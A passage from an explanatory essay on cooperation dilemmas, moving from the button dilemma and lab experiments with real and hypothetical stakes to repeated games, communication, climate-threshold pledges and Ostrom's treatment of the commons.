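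The story also changes what blue means. People who press Urban's blue button threaten nobody, but some of the marchers want to destroy the other clan, and saving them might allow them to attack again next year. The reader who switched from blue to red asked how the feud had started and what the marchers planned to do to their rivals. Both questions matter morally and neither arises in Urban's version, so the switch doesn't show that blue was the wrong answer to that version.

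We also can't tell which of the new features changed the reader's mind. It might have been the marchers' violent aims, their being adults who know the danger, or the narrator's belief that the effort would be better spent on persuasion. A variant could keep the same numbers, spears and lack of time but have the clan march to bring back kidnapped children. If the reader then chose blue again, the marchers' violent aims would be the most likely explanation for the earlier change of mind.

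## Do choices in one-shot experiments predict behaviour outside them?

Neither the reader who changed colours over the clan story nor anyone who voted in Urban's poll had anything to lose by their answer. When Konovalov and colleagues turned the same dilemma into a game for money, most people still cooperated. But someone who risks £1 for strangers in an experiment might not turn up to build a flood barrier. Economists have often tested whether games like this one predict what people do elsewhere, with very mixed results.

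### The button dilemma for money

In the summer of 2024 Konovalov and colleagues recruited 98 people online and put them in groups of seven. Each player chose between two shapes. The safe shape, equivalent to red, always paid £1. The cooperative shape, equivalent to blue, paid £1 if at least four of the seven chose it and nothing if fewer did. The groups stayed the same for ten rounds, and players saw the totals after each one.

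Besides this baseline, the experiment had a Low Cost version, in which failed cooperators still got 50p, and a High Reward version, in which every £1 became £2.

| Version | Players | Cooperative choices, all rounds | Cooperative choices, first round | Rounds in which cooperation succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42 | 70% | 71% | 90% |
| Low Cost | 42 | 59% | 64% | 58% |
| High Reward | 14 | 44% | 71% | 55% |

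Concern for others explains the baseline result. Konovalov and colleagues use a standard model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which players value their own money and, to a lesser degree, everyone else's. Careless clicking doesn't explain the result, because people who click at random cooperate only half the time.

In the earlier example, a player expected each of the others to cooperate with probability 0.7. In the baseline version, cooperating costs that player 7p on average and earns the others 56p, about eight times as much.

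The Low Cost version halves both amounts, to 3.5p and 28p, and the High Reward version doubles them, to 14p and £1.11. The ratio is the same in all three versions, so a player with the same expectations who cares enough to cooperate in one should cooperate in the others. But cooperation was lower in both alternatives. A dislike of inequality can't explain this either, because Low Cost narrows the gap between players and High Reward widens it.

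Konovalov and colleagues' solution is to let concern for other people's money taper off as the amounts grow. As an illustration, suppose a player values the others' earnings by the square root of their total. In the baseline, a pivotal choice raises that total from £3 to £6 and its square root by 0.72, for a risk of £1. In High Reward the total goes from £6 to £12, which raises the square root by 1.01, but the player now risks £2, so the gain per pound is only 0.51. In Low Cost the gain per pound is 0.66. Players who were only just willing to cooperate in the baseline would stop in both alternatives. (The paper's algebra for Low Cost overlooks the fact that the player's own risk halves too, but this example allows for it and still predicts a fall.)

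These differences may be due to chance, though. The High Reward version had only two groups, and people in a group respond to each other, so its 14 players amount to far fewer than 14 independent observations. If one group had succeeded in all ten rounds and the other in just one, the success rate would have been the observed 55%. In the first round, the closest to Urban's one-shot game, exactly the same share of players cooperated in High Reward as in the baseline, and the gap opened only later. The difference in individual choices between Low Cost and the baseline was small enough to be due to chance.

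### Do people do what they say they would?

Across the three versions, the first-round cooperation rate was 68%, close to the share of people who chose blue in the large online polls. That is some reassurance about the polls, but the experiment and the polls differ in much more than payment. A cleaner test gives people the same decision with and without real money.

*Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) reports experiments in which people divided real or imaginary money between themselves and another person. In the first, 1,195 participants divided £1. They were about equally selfish with real and imaginary money, though the imaginary divisions clustered more tightly around an even split. In the second, 308 participants divided £5, and those with real money kept more than those with imaginary money.

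Another study of 299 people found that many who read the usual instructions for a hypothetical game still expected to be paid. Only a blunt statement that "unfortunately, the money is not real" corrected this. Some experiments that found no difference between real and imaginary money may therefore have compared two groups that both thought they were playing for real money. Urban's poll could not have caused similar confusion, because no respondent expected to die.

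*Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) cites an older review of 36 studies, 26 of which found that removing real stakes changed the typical response on at least one measure. The problem is especially bad for questions about what people would pay for public goods such as environmental protection, where estimates of the average overstatement range from 35% to 200%.

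Fitzgerald's main point concerns experiments that change something and measure the effect. Even if real and hypothetical stakes produce the same average answer, they may not produce the same effect. Suppose researchers raise the threshold in the button dilemma from 50% to 80%, once in a poll and once for money, with these invented results:

| | 50% threshold | 80% threshold | Average | Effect of raising the threshold |
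|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 60% blue | 60% blue | 60% | None |
| Real money | 70% blue | 50% blue | 60% | 20 points fewer |

The threshold mattered only to people with money at stake. Someone who compared only the averages would miss this and conclude that payment made no difference. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and something else, and found that comparing averages across stakes often led to a different conclusion from comparing the effect of the other factor across stakes. So the match between the polls and the first round of the money game doesn't show that a change of wording or threshold would have the same effect in both.

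In *Experimental methods*, an essay on the customs of experimental economics, Gneezy warns that paying participants a little can crowd out motives they already had, while paying them a great deal can make them choke under pressure. Someone who would gladly help a stranger for nothing may think only about the money in a game played for £1.

In a 2018 trolley-style experiment by Bostyn and colleagues, participants could let five live mice receive an electric shock or press a button to shock one mouse instead. The shock was fake, but participants didn't know that. People who only imagined this choice were about twice as likely to leave the button alone as people who faced it. Participants' answers to standard hypothetical dilemmas also failed to predict what they did with the mice. This second result is a more serious problem for thought experiments, because researchers could correct for answers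 that were all off by the same amount, but not for answers that don't show who will press the button.

### A dispute about the laboratory

Choices in experiments may not predict behaviour outside them, even when participants play for real money. In 2007 Steven Levitt and John List gave reasons to doubt that experiments on generosity and cooperation generalise. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) summarises these reasons as six complications. Experimenters watch the participants. The participants are rarely anonymous. They bring in outside associations that the experimenter can't control. The stakes and the people both differ from those in ordinary life. The experimenter also restricts what participants can do and for how long.

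Colin Camerer replied in 2011 that most experiments test general theories, which ought to hold in a laboratory as well as elsewhere, so an experiment doesn't need to resemble any particular place. This is similar to Cartwright's point that Galileo didn't need a rough slope. Camerer also argued that where researchers had deliberately matched the laboratory to a real setting, results from the two usually agreed.

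The reply works well for a claim such as "nobody will ever cooperate without a reward", because the results from the groups of seven refute it, however artificial their task was. It works less well for a claim that six or seven people in ten would take a risk for strangers, because that share may depend on all of the features Levitt and List listed.

Both sides had little systematic evidence. Pacific Standard's *Do Economics Experiments Have Anything to Do With Reality?* quotes the economists Daniel Herbst and Alexandre Mas, who complained that nobody had compared laboratory and field estimates of the same quantity across more than a few studies. They did so for the effect of productive colleagues on a worker's output and found that the two sets of estimates were similar. In psychology, *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* covers 217 comparisons of laboratory and field results from 82 meta-analyses.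 Laboratory findings about work and organisations predicted field results most reliably, while those from social psychology most often reversed direction in the field.

Those comparisons concern average effects. Laboratory results could match the average and still be no help in predicting which participants will be generous next week.

### Seven games and a box to carry

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested whether games can identify generous people. They invited 363 volunteers, mostly current and former students, to three sessions at the London School of Economics in one week. On the second day the volunteers played seven one-shot games for money, including a public goods game and two dictator games. On the third day they did an unrelated task and collected £30, some of it in small coins.

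As each person left the laboratory, a research assistant waiting outside made one of five requests. Some people were asked to help carry two boxes to the basement, and 88% did. Others were asked to lend their phone to the assistant, whose own had run out of battery, and 70% did. The rest were asked for a donation. Of those asked to give to a children's charity, 58% gave something, compared with 33% for an environmental charity and 50% for the laboratory itself.

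Choices in the games barely predicted who helped outside them. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside, and only one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Even cooperation in the public goods game did not reliably predict giving to the environmental charity.

The experiment was better at ruling out strong links than weak ones. Each volunteer met only one assistant, so only 44 to 73 people faced each situation. With 50 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.28 to count as significant, so a real but modest link would usually not be detected.

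The wider literature suggests a modest link. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) published a meta-analysis of earlier work alongside their study. In it, 39.7% of the correlations between games and field behaviour were statistically significant, and the average correlation was 0.14. If half of all people cooperated in a game and half helped a stranger outside it, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that 57% of the cooperators helped, compared with 43% of everyone else.

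### One act is a noisy measure

One-shot games may predict helping poorly partly because a single act of helping depends on circumstances, such as whether the person asked to carry a box is late, tired or wearing a good coat. One act is therefore weak evidence of how helpful a person generally is, and no game could predict it well.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, tracked people's everyday helpfulness for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. Single acts correlated weakly with choices in the games, but the correlation rose substantially as the researchers combined more acts.

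A standard formula shows why this happens. If two single measurements of the same person correlate at *r*, the average of *k* measurements has a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that helpfulness on one day correlates at 0.2 with helpfulness on another, and one play of a game correlates at 0.5 with another play. The average of 14 days then has a reliability of 0.78, and the average of seven plays has a reliability of 0.88. If people's underlying generosity in games and in life correlates at 0.5, a researcher will find a correlation of about 0.16 when comparing one play with one day, and about 0.41 when comparing the two averages.

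Combining measurements can reveal an existing link, but it can't make a game about dividing money relevant to behaviour that has different causes. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) tried to make the game itself more relevant. They began with an ordinary dictator game between students and added features of a charity collection one at a time. The recipient became someone in real need, the player had to earn the money, and the request came face to face. A few days later, each participant walked past a woman collecting for charity in a university square.

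The correlation between choices in the game and donations rose sharply as the game came to resemble the collection. But when the same people received an email about volunteering some weeks later, the added features didn't help predict who clicked the link. The improved game measured willingness to give cash to a person asking for it, which apparently has little to do with interest in volunteering.

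### Fishers and forests

One of the best-known cases where choices in an experiment did predict behaviour outside it comes from fishers in Brazil who depend on a shared resource. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2011) had them play a public goods game, then looked at the size of the holes in their nets and traps. Small holes catch young animals before they can breed, which leaves less for everybody. The fishers who contributed more in the game tended to use larger holes. So did those who were more patient in a separate test, which makes sense because the benefit of sparing young animals comes only later.

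Devesh Rustagi and colleagues (2010) studied 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia, using an experiment to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when their partner does. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully. Conditional cooperators also spent more time guarding the forest, so the experiment may have predicted the forest's condition partly by identifying who would guard it.

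Both studies had two advantages over one that used a box in a corridor. First, their measures were closer to Wang and Navarro-Martinez's combined measure than to a single act, because a fisher uses the same net day after day and the state of a forest reflects years of behaviour by a whole group. Second, the game resembled the participants' daily problem, since taking more for oneself left less for the others.

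These two studies are also more favourable than most of the research. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's review of earlier studies lists seven with clear positive results, including these two, five that found no correlation, and 14 with mixed results. They suspect that journals publish positive results more readily. One of the studies that found no correlation, by Voors and colleagues (2012), concluded that choices in such games had "no predictive power" for behaviour in natural settings.

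### One choice in 125 countries

*Homo cooperans* (2026), by Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk, reports the largest experiment of this kind, in which 101,123 people in 125 countries made a binary choice. The Gallup World Poll interviewed them by telephone or in person, using samples chosen to represent each country's population. Interviewers told each participant that they had an unknown partner from the same country, and the two chose separately. The table gives the amounts used in the United States.

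| | Partner takes $70 | Partner takes $100 |
|---|---|---|
| **You take $70** | $70 each, and $400 goes to fight global warming | $70 for you, $100 for your partner |
| **You take $100** | $100 for you, $70 for your partner | $100 each |

A purely selfish player does better by taking the $100, whatever the others choose. Cooperation can also achieve something here that it can't in the button dilemma, where everyone choosing red is as good as everyone choosing blue. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper based on about half the sample, reports that the donation went to a charity that offset a ton of carbon dioxide for about $28. At that price, $400 would offset about 14 tons, slightly less than a typical American's annual emissions.

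Worldwide, 69% of people chose to cooperate. The share ranged from 28% in Egypt to about 92% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan, and it was above half in 121 of the 125 countries. The University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026) reports that people expected only 47% to cooperate on average, and that they underestimated cooperation in 124 countries. In Germany, 86% cooperated, but Germans expected only 47.6% to.

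Those expectations matter for the same reason that Ana's do. Cooperating costs $30 and triggers the donation only if the partner cooperates too. Someone who thinks the probability of this is 0.47 expects to raise $188 for the climate on average by cooperating, which is worthwhile if they value a dollar for the charity at least as much as 16 cents for themselves. If they knew the true probability was 0.69, the threshold would be 11 cents.

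The experiment also tested whether expectations can be changed. Before choosing, half the sample was told that most of the world's population regards climate change as a serious problem (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2026). This raised their expectations of other people and their willingness to cooperate. The information may also have made climate change itself seem more important, so higher expectations are not the only possible explanation for the extra cooperation.

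The stakes were real for most participants, but very small. In 11 countries the choice was hypothetical. From the other 114, the researchers would draw one at random and pay a tenth of its participants. If every country was equally likely to be drawn, a participant's decision had about a 1 in 1,140 chance of counting, so cooperating cost less than three cents on average. People in the dictator-game experiments behaved differently when £5 was certain than when it was only a possibility, so 69% may be a poor estimate of how many would hand over $30 in cash.

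Andre and colleagues compared countries' cooperation rates in their experiment with behaviour outside it. A cooperation rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a full COVID-19 vaccination rate about 9 percentage points higher across 123 countries, and with about ten more blood donations per 1,000 people across 113 countries. The rates also correlated with cooperation rates in a prisoner's dilemma that other researchers had run in 42 countries. They did not correlate at all with a cooperation index that Spadaro and colleagues had extracted from a large collection of older experiments. Andre and colleagues think this may be because the older experiments differed so much in design.

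The vaccination result is hard to interpret because cooperation rates also rise with national income (the correlation with log GDP per person is 0.62). Rich countries could buy vaccines sooner and run better blood services, and these simple comparisons don't adjust for that. An earlier study by Romano and colleagues, which Andre and colleagues cite, found no consistent link between countries' cooperation rates and helpful behaviour during the pandemic.

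Even a perfect correlation between countries would not show that people who cooperate in the game are more likely to cooperate outside it. Suppose 90% of people in one country cooperate in the game and 90% are vaccinated, while both figures are 50% in another country. Within each country, cooperators and defectors could still be equally likely to be vaccinated.

### What the successful predictions have in common

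The games predicted behaviour best when they resembled it and when people did it repeatedly or in large numbers. The charity version of the dictator game met the first condition, the 14 days of tracked behaviour met the second, and the Brazilian and Ethiopian studies met both, while the box and the phone met neither. This pattern fits most of the evidence, but the negative results from other communities show that a plausible game can fail to predict behaviour even where people share a resource.

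Researchers can also easily find a resemblance after seeing the results. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that economists have no agreed list of situations that each game should predict. A game's defenders can therefore dismiss a failed prediction as one the game was never meant to make, and find an analogy to explain any success. In 52 papers from leading journals, they found that researchers had linked these games to matters as varied as tipping, military action, splitting a restaurant bill and shunning unfriendly colleagues. They propose that the links specialists mention most often should guide what future studies test.

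The button dilemma has the same problem. Konovalov and colleagues compare their game to an uprising against a dictatorship, a chess championship and a seminar, all of which need enough people to take part. But joining a failed uprising can get a person killed, while attending a seminar with too few people only wastes some time. Someone who chose the cooperative shape in all ten rounds might attend seminars but stay home during an uprising. The experiment didn't measure what its players did in either situation.

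## What changes when people choose repeatedly and can talk?

People who expect to meet again can reward cooperation and punish its absence, which can make cooperating worthwhile even for the selfish. For example, if someone skips a seminar, their colleagues may later skip that person's talk in return. But someone who stays at home during an uprising may never face the choice again.

### The threat of permanent defection

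Suppose a player in a prisoner's dilemma gets 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. After each round, the same two players play again with probability δ, so they play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Both use a strategy called Grim: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever.

A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) on average over the whole game. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

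3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least one half. A player who defects gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so defecting doesn't leave the player better off if they can expect at least one more round on average.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, write the general condition as δ ≥ *g*/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator divided by the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Both numbers are 2 in this example, so *g* is 1. The two robbers' payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 also give *g* = 1. The threat is believable because once both players are defecting, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

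John Nash had already seen this in the early 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described the Grim strategy in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. Their game, however, had a fixed length of a hundred rounds. The last round is effectively a one-shot game, so selfish players defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nash doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred moves.

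### Almost anything can be an equilibrium

Both players always defecting is also an equilibrium, however likely another round is, and there are many stranger ones. Suppose A and B both cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds A defects while B cooperates. Over a long game, A averages 4 a round and B averages 1.5. If each threatens to defect forever after any departure from the pattern, and there is a 90% chance of another round, B does better to keep to the pattern, because breaking it would leave B with 1 a round from then on.

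The folk theorem generalises this. If players are patient enough (δ is close enough to 1), an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs possible in the game, as long as each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves. In this example, that minimum is 1.

This flexibility makes the theory hard to test. Whether two neighbours cooperate, exploit each other or stop speaking, somebody can find an equilibrium to match. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Repetition makes both cooperation and permanent exploitation possible, so saying that real life is repeated and cooperation wins in the long run is not an adequate answer to the button dilemma.

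A player who isn't sure what their partner will do faces something like a stag hunt, though economists often assume that players will find the equilibrium that is best for everyone. The table assumes payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a partner who either plays Grim or always defects. It shows how confident a player must be that the partner is playing Grim before it makes sense to do the same.

| Chance of another round | Expected number of rounds | Confidence needed |
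|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6% |

When the chance of another round is one half, cooperation is an equilibrium, but any doubt that the other player is playing Grim makes defecting the better choice. The payoff for cooperating with a defector also matters, even though it doesn't appear in the condition for Grim. If that payoff were −15 instead of 0, the minimum δ would still be one half, but with a 0.75 chance of another round, a player would need to be 80% confident that the other was playing Grim, instead of 20%. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that very few of the 20 players cooperated in an experiment that used an equivalent game.

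### Short and long games in the laboratory

Experimenters can't run an infinite game, so they have a computer end the game with a fixed probability after each round. When a game ends, participants start a new one with someone else. Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. The table gives their estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a game with payoffs equivalent to 4, 3, 1 and 0.

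| Chance of another round | Expected number of rounds | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 1.1 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 9.5 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate only slightly more when they expect a long game than when they expect a short one. After 14 games, that difference has grown from 13 percentage points to 61. People seem to learn from their partners, since a player whose last partner opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game by cooperating.

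The theory predicts more accurately where cooperation will fail than where it will succeed. By the seventh game, only 14% of players cooperated when cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, but still only 49% did when it could. Rates were high only when cooperating made sense even for a player who seriously doubted their partner.

People also cooperate less if they know when the game will end, as the backwards argument suggests. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that might end at any time with games of a fixed length, and found more cooperation in the open-ended ones. In fixed-length games, cooperation usually collapses in the last round.

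These results complicate the search for generous people described earlier. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a study in which giving in a dictator game predicted cooperation in a repeated game only when cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium. When it could, most players said they cooperated to earn the most points in the long run. A one-shot test of kindness may therefore be a poor predictor of who will cooperate with a neighbour for years, because selfish people also have a reason to cooperate.

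Real neighbours also make mistakes, and a player using Grim never cooperates again after seeing one. In most versions of an experiment by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, a computer reversed each choice with a probability of one in eight, and players saw only the choices that resulted. Two players using Grim would cooperate for about four rounds on average before an error set off permanent defection. Most participants were more tolerant. Strategies that overlooked an isolated defection, or returned to cooperation after punishing one, accounted for 47% of play without errors and 74% with them.

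### Larger groups

In repeated public goods games, people usually contribute something at first and then less as the rounds go by, unless the experimenter adds a mechanism such as punishment or communication (Rockenbach and Wolff, 2017).

In theory, the threat of permanent defection can work in a group. Suppose four people have 20 points each, and the experimenter multiplies whatever they put in the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally. If all four contribute everything, each gets 32. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything gets 44, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A defector therefore gains 12 points once but gets 12 fewer in every later round, so a selfish player will cooperate if the chance of another round is at least one half, as in the two-player game.

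But the threat requires the three people who did nothing wrong to stop contributing because of one defector, and from then on they lose as much in each round as the defector does. It also requires each member to trust all the others to cooperate. If each of the other three is 80% likely to cooperate, and their choices are independent, the chance that all three will is only 51%. In a group of 100, even if each of the others is 99% likely to cooperate, the chance that they all will is only 37%. Members could agree to ignore a few defectors, but that would give each member a reason to be one of them.

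*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys models of this problem and emphasises that the answer depends on who deals with whom, what they know about each other, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. In experiments too, repetition alone isn't a dependable remedy. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, analysed 2,340 estimates of cooperation from six decades of research and found no consistent benefit from keeping the same partners. In the main statistical model in *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*, keeping the same partners helped more when players could reward or punish each other directly, as people do in communities that design their own sanctions.

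Cooperation doesn't always decline when groups choose repeatedly, though. In the baseline version of Konovalov and colleagues' button game, it stayed at around 70% over ten rounds, probably because the safe choice pays no more than the cooperative one when cooperation succeeds. Members of a successful group therefore gain nothing by switching, whereas in a public goods game the temptation to stop contributing is greatest when everyone else is contributing.

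### Treating different people differently

Biologists use the prisoner's dilemma to study how cooperation could evolve among creatures that don't plan. In the standard model, each individual has one probability of cooperating with anyone it meets. Individuals who cooperate less get higher payoffs and leave more offspring. In Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), the physicist Alexandre Morozov says that in such simulated populations, everyone ends up defecting within about 500 generations.

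In *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Morozov and Feigel (2026) change one assumption by letting the probability of cooperating depend on the opponent. A type that many others cooperate with gets high payoffs and spreads quickly, until its members mostly meet each other. The population then collapses unless they also cooperate among themselves, in which case it can remain cooperative until a mutant type displaces them.

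This model allows cooperation to evolve but doesn't guarantee it. AlphaGalileo's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* describes two simulated populations over 2,000 generations, one of which became almost completely cooperative while the other became selfish. The mechanism doesn't need family ties, reputations or deliberate reciprocity, but individuals must recognise their opponents consistently over several encounters, so it couldn't work in a secret ballot among eight billion strangers. Morozov called it a stretch to apply the model to modern human societies.

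### What talking adds

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, talking shouldn't help selfish players. They can promise to stay silent, but each still does better by confessing, whatever the other does, and nobody can punish a broken promise.

In experiments, people cooperate much more when they can talk. David Sally's 1995 review of 35 years of research found that talking raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could talk was more cooperative than about 84% of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. It was larger in bigger groups, and it didn't differ significantly whether people talked before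 or during a repeated game.

In *Covenants without Swords*, Bicchieri (2002) considers two explanations for why discussion increases cooperation in one-shot games. It might make people feel that they belong to a group, or it might activate social norms, such as keeping promises. Bicchieri favours the second explanation. If that is right, talk works partly by changing what people want to do, so the payoffs the experimenter set no longer describe the game they are playing.

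In the button dilemma, talk could also change what people expect others to do. If Ana believes other people's promises to press blue, she will see less risk in pressing it herself, and even a slight concern for strangers may be enough to persuade her. But eight billion people can't all meet face to face, so most of their discussion would be closer to Balliet's written messages. Even the bigger groups in the experiments were tiny by comparison.

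### Pledges and a hidden threshold

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether pledges can prevent a shared disaster. In the experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game only once, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member. In the simplest version, every member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and announced a pledge, but neither was binding.

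If everyone else buys 15 chips, the last member can spend €6 on 15 more and avoid losing €15. Everybody's contribution is needed, so nobody can leave the work to the others. Everyone buying nothing is also an equilibrium, because one person can't reach 150 chips alone. The group has to coordinate, much as in the stag hunt, and pledges help with that.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely, and the students learned its value only after buying. Within that range, each extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each member, and the chip's ordinary benefit of €0.05 brings the total to €0.20. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.20 to the buyer but €2 to the group, so the students again face a prisoner's dilemma.

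| | Threshold known to be 150 | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposed target | 152 chips | 166 chips |
| Average pledge per person | 14.7 chips | 15.8 chips |
| Average group contribution | 151 chips | 77 chips |
| Groups that avoided disaster | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Students with an uncertain threshold pledged slightly more than those who knew the threshold, but gave about half as much. Most of them (82%) broke their pledges, while 98% of those who knew the threshold gave at least what they had promised. Two groups with a known threshold failed, each because one member gave far less than promised.

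Barrett and Dannenberg ran both versions again with an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20. All ten groups with a known threshold now avoided disaster, and all ten with an uncertain one failed to. Groups could therefore avoid disaster without knowing how bad it would be, but not without knowing what would trigger it.

The amount of uncertainty about the threshold also matters. With these payoffs, a selfish member has reason to buy the last expensive chip needed for complete safety only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. In a later experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour was highly sensitive to the amount of uncertainty near a dividing line of this kind.

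They argue that this helps explain why countries agree on a climate target and then pledge too little to meet it, since nobody knows exactly where the dangerous thresholds lie. But the students weren't told that the game had anything to do with climate, and ten students with equal budgets differ greatly from countries at a climate summit. The experiment is therefore better evidence that uncertainty can ruin an agreement than that it has ruined the one on climate.

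The exact 50% threshold in Urban's button dilemma doesn't make cooperation look too easy, because an uncertain threshold wouldn't have the same effect there. The expensive chips cost €1 even when the group succeeds, while a blue presser loses nothing if blue wins. If everyone pledged blue and believed each other, they would be safe whether the threshold was 30% or 70%, and nobody would gain by switching to red.

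### Choices that really happen once

Some real decisions are made outside any long relationship, though critics of one-shot models sometimes write as if none were. A person deciding whether to help a stranger in a burning building may never see any of the others involved again, and may not survive to respond to what they did.

Whether a decision counts as one-shot depends more on whether other people can respond to it than on how rare it is. A motorway café serves customers every day, but a traveller who will never come back can leave without tipping and suffer no consequences. A village may vote only once, and irreversibly, on whether to build a dam, but if the vote is by show of hands, neighbours can hold each other's votes against them for decades. To tell whether a one-shot model fits, we can ask whether others will find out what a person did while they can still treat that person differently.

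To include anonymity in the calculation for Grim, suppose the other player notices a defection only with probability *q*. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the chance of another round must then be at least 1/(1 + *q*) to sustain cooperation. If players notice every defection, this is one half, as before. If they notice one in ten, it rises to about 0.91, which means an expected game of at least 11 rounds. In a perfectly secret ballot *q* is zero, and no realistic amount of repetition is enough. Each secret vote in a national election is therefore still a one-shot choice for this purpose, even though elections recur.

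Irreversible harm can also make a repeated game close to a one-shot game. Suppose two fishers will share a bay next year only if the fish survive, and there is a 60% chance that warming water will kill the fish whatever the fishers do. The chance of another round is then at most 40%, which is too low for the threat of retaliation next year to restrain a selfish fisher with these payoffs. If overfishing itself might kill the fish, the calculation must also include the future catch that a fisher protects by holding back.

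For decisions that happen only once, the first-game results in Dal Bó and Fréchette's table may be a better guide than the later ones. Participants had learned to defect after playing 14 very short games, but people facing a burning building or Urban's vote don't get that practice.

However, people who choose only once can still talk beforehand. Barrett and Dannenberg's students played once, and their pledges still worked when they knew the threshold. Someone who uses a one-shot model therefore needs a separate reason for assuming that people can't talk first. The prisoner's dilemma provides one by putting the prisoners in separate cells, but Urban's wording gives no reason why people couldn't talk.

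## What changes when people can make and enforce rules?

In the climate experiment at Magdeburg, most students who didn't know the threshold broke their pledges, and the rest of the group could do nothing about it. Groups outside the laboratory often can, by setting quotas, appointing guards and fining people who take too much. These measures are parts of an institution, which is a lasting set of rules, with ways to monitor and enforce them, that shapes what people may do and the consequences they face. Players in the prisoner's dilemma can't build one, and for about twenty years many writers on shared resources assumed that real people couldn't either.

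### From a pasture to a prisoner's dilemma

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagines a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds an animal gets all the money from selling it but suffers only a share of the damage from overgrazing. Every herder therefore keeps adding animals, and together they ruin the pasture.

Suppose there are ten herders. An extra animal is worth 1 to its owner and does 1.5 worth of damage, which all ten share equally. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.15, so he is better off adding the animal. But if all ten add one, each gains 1 and loses 1.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, although Hardin doesn't use that term, as Strether notes in *Elinor Ostrom on the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out the similarity in the 1970s.

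The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gives a two-player version in *Reflections on the Commons*, the first chapter of her book *Governing the Commons*. Two herders share a meadow that can feed a limited number of animals. Each can graze either half that number or as many as they can sell at a profit.

| | B restrains | B grazes freely |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **A grazes freely** | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

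Grazing freely is worth 1 more whatever the other herder does, so both do it and both end up with nothing.

Writers drew two opposite policies from this model. William Ophuls argued in 1973 that cooperation couldn't solve environmental problems and wrote of "the tragic necessity of Leviathan", meaning a state with the power to coerce. Robert J. Smith argued in 1981 that the only way to avoid the tragedy was to replace common property with private property. Ostrom points out that state control and private property can't both be the only solution. Both policies also assume that someone other than the herders must impose the solution.

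Dividing the meadow has problems that the payoff table doesn't show. If rain falls on one half this year and the other half next year, one herder will be short of grass each year, whereas herders who share the whole meadow can move their animals to the grass. Fencing also costs money, and some resources, such as fish in the sea, can't be fenced.

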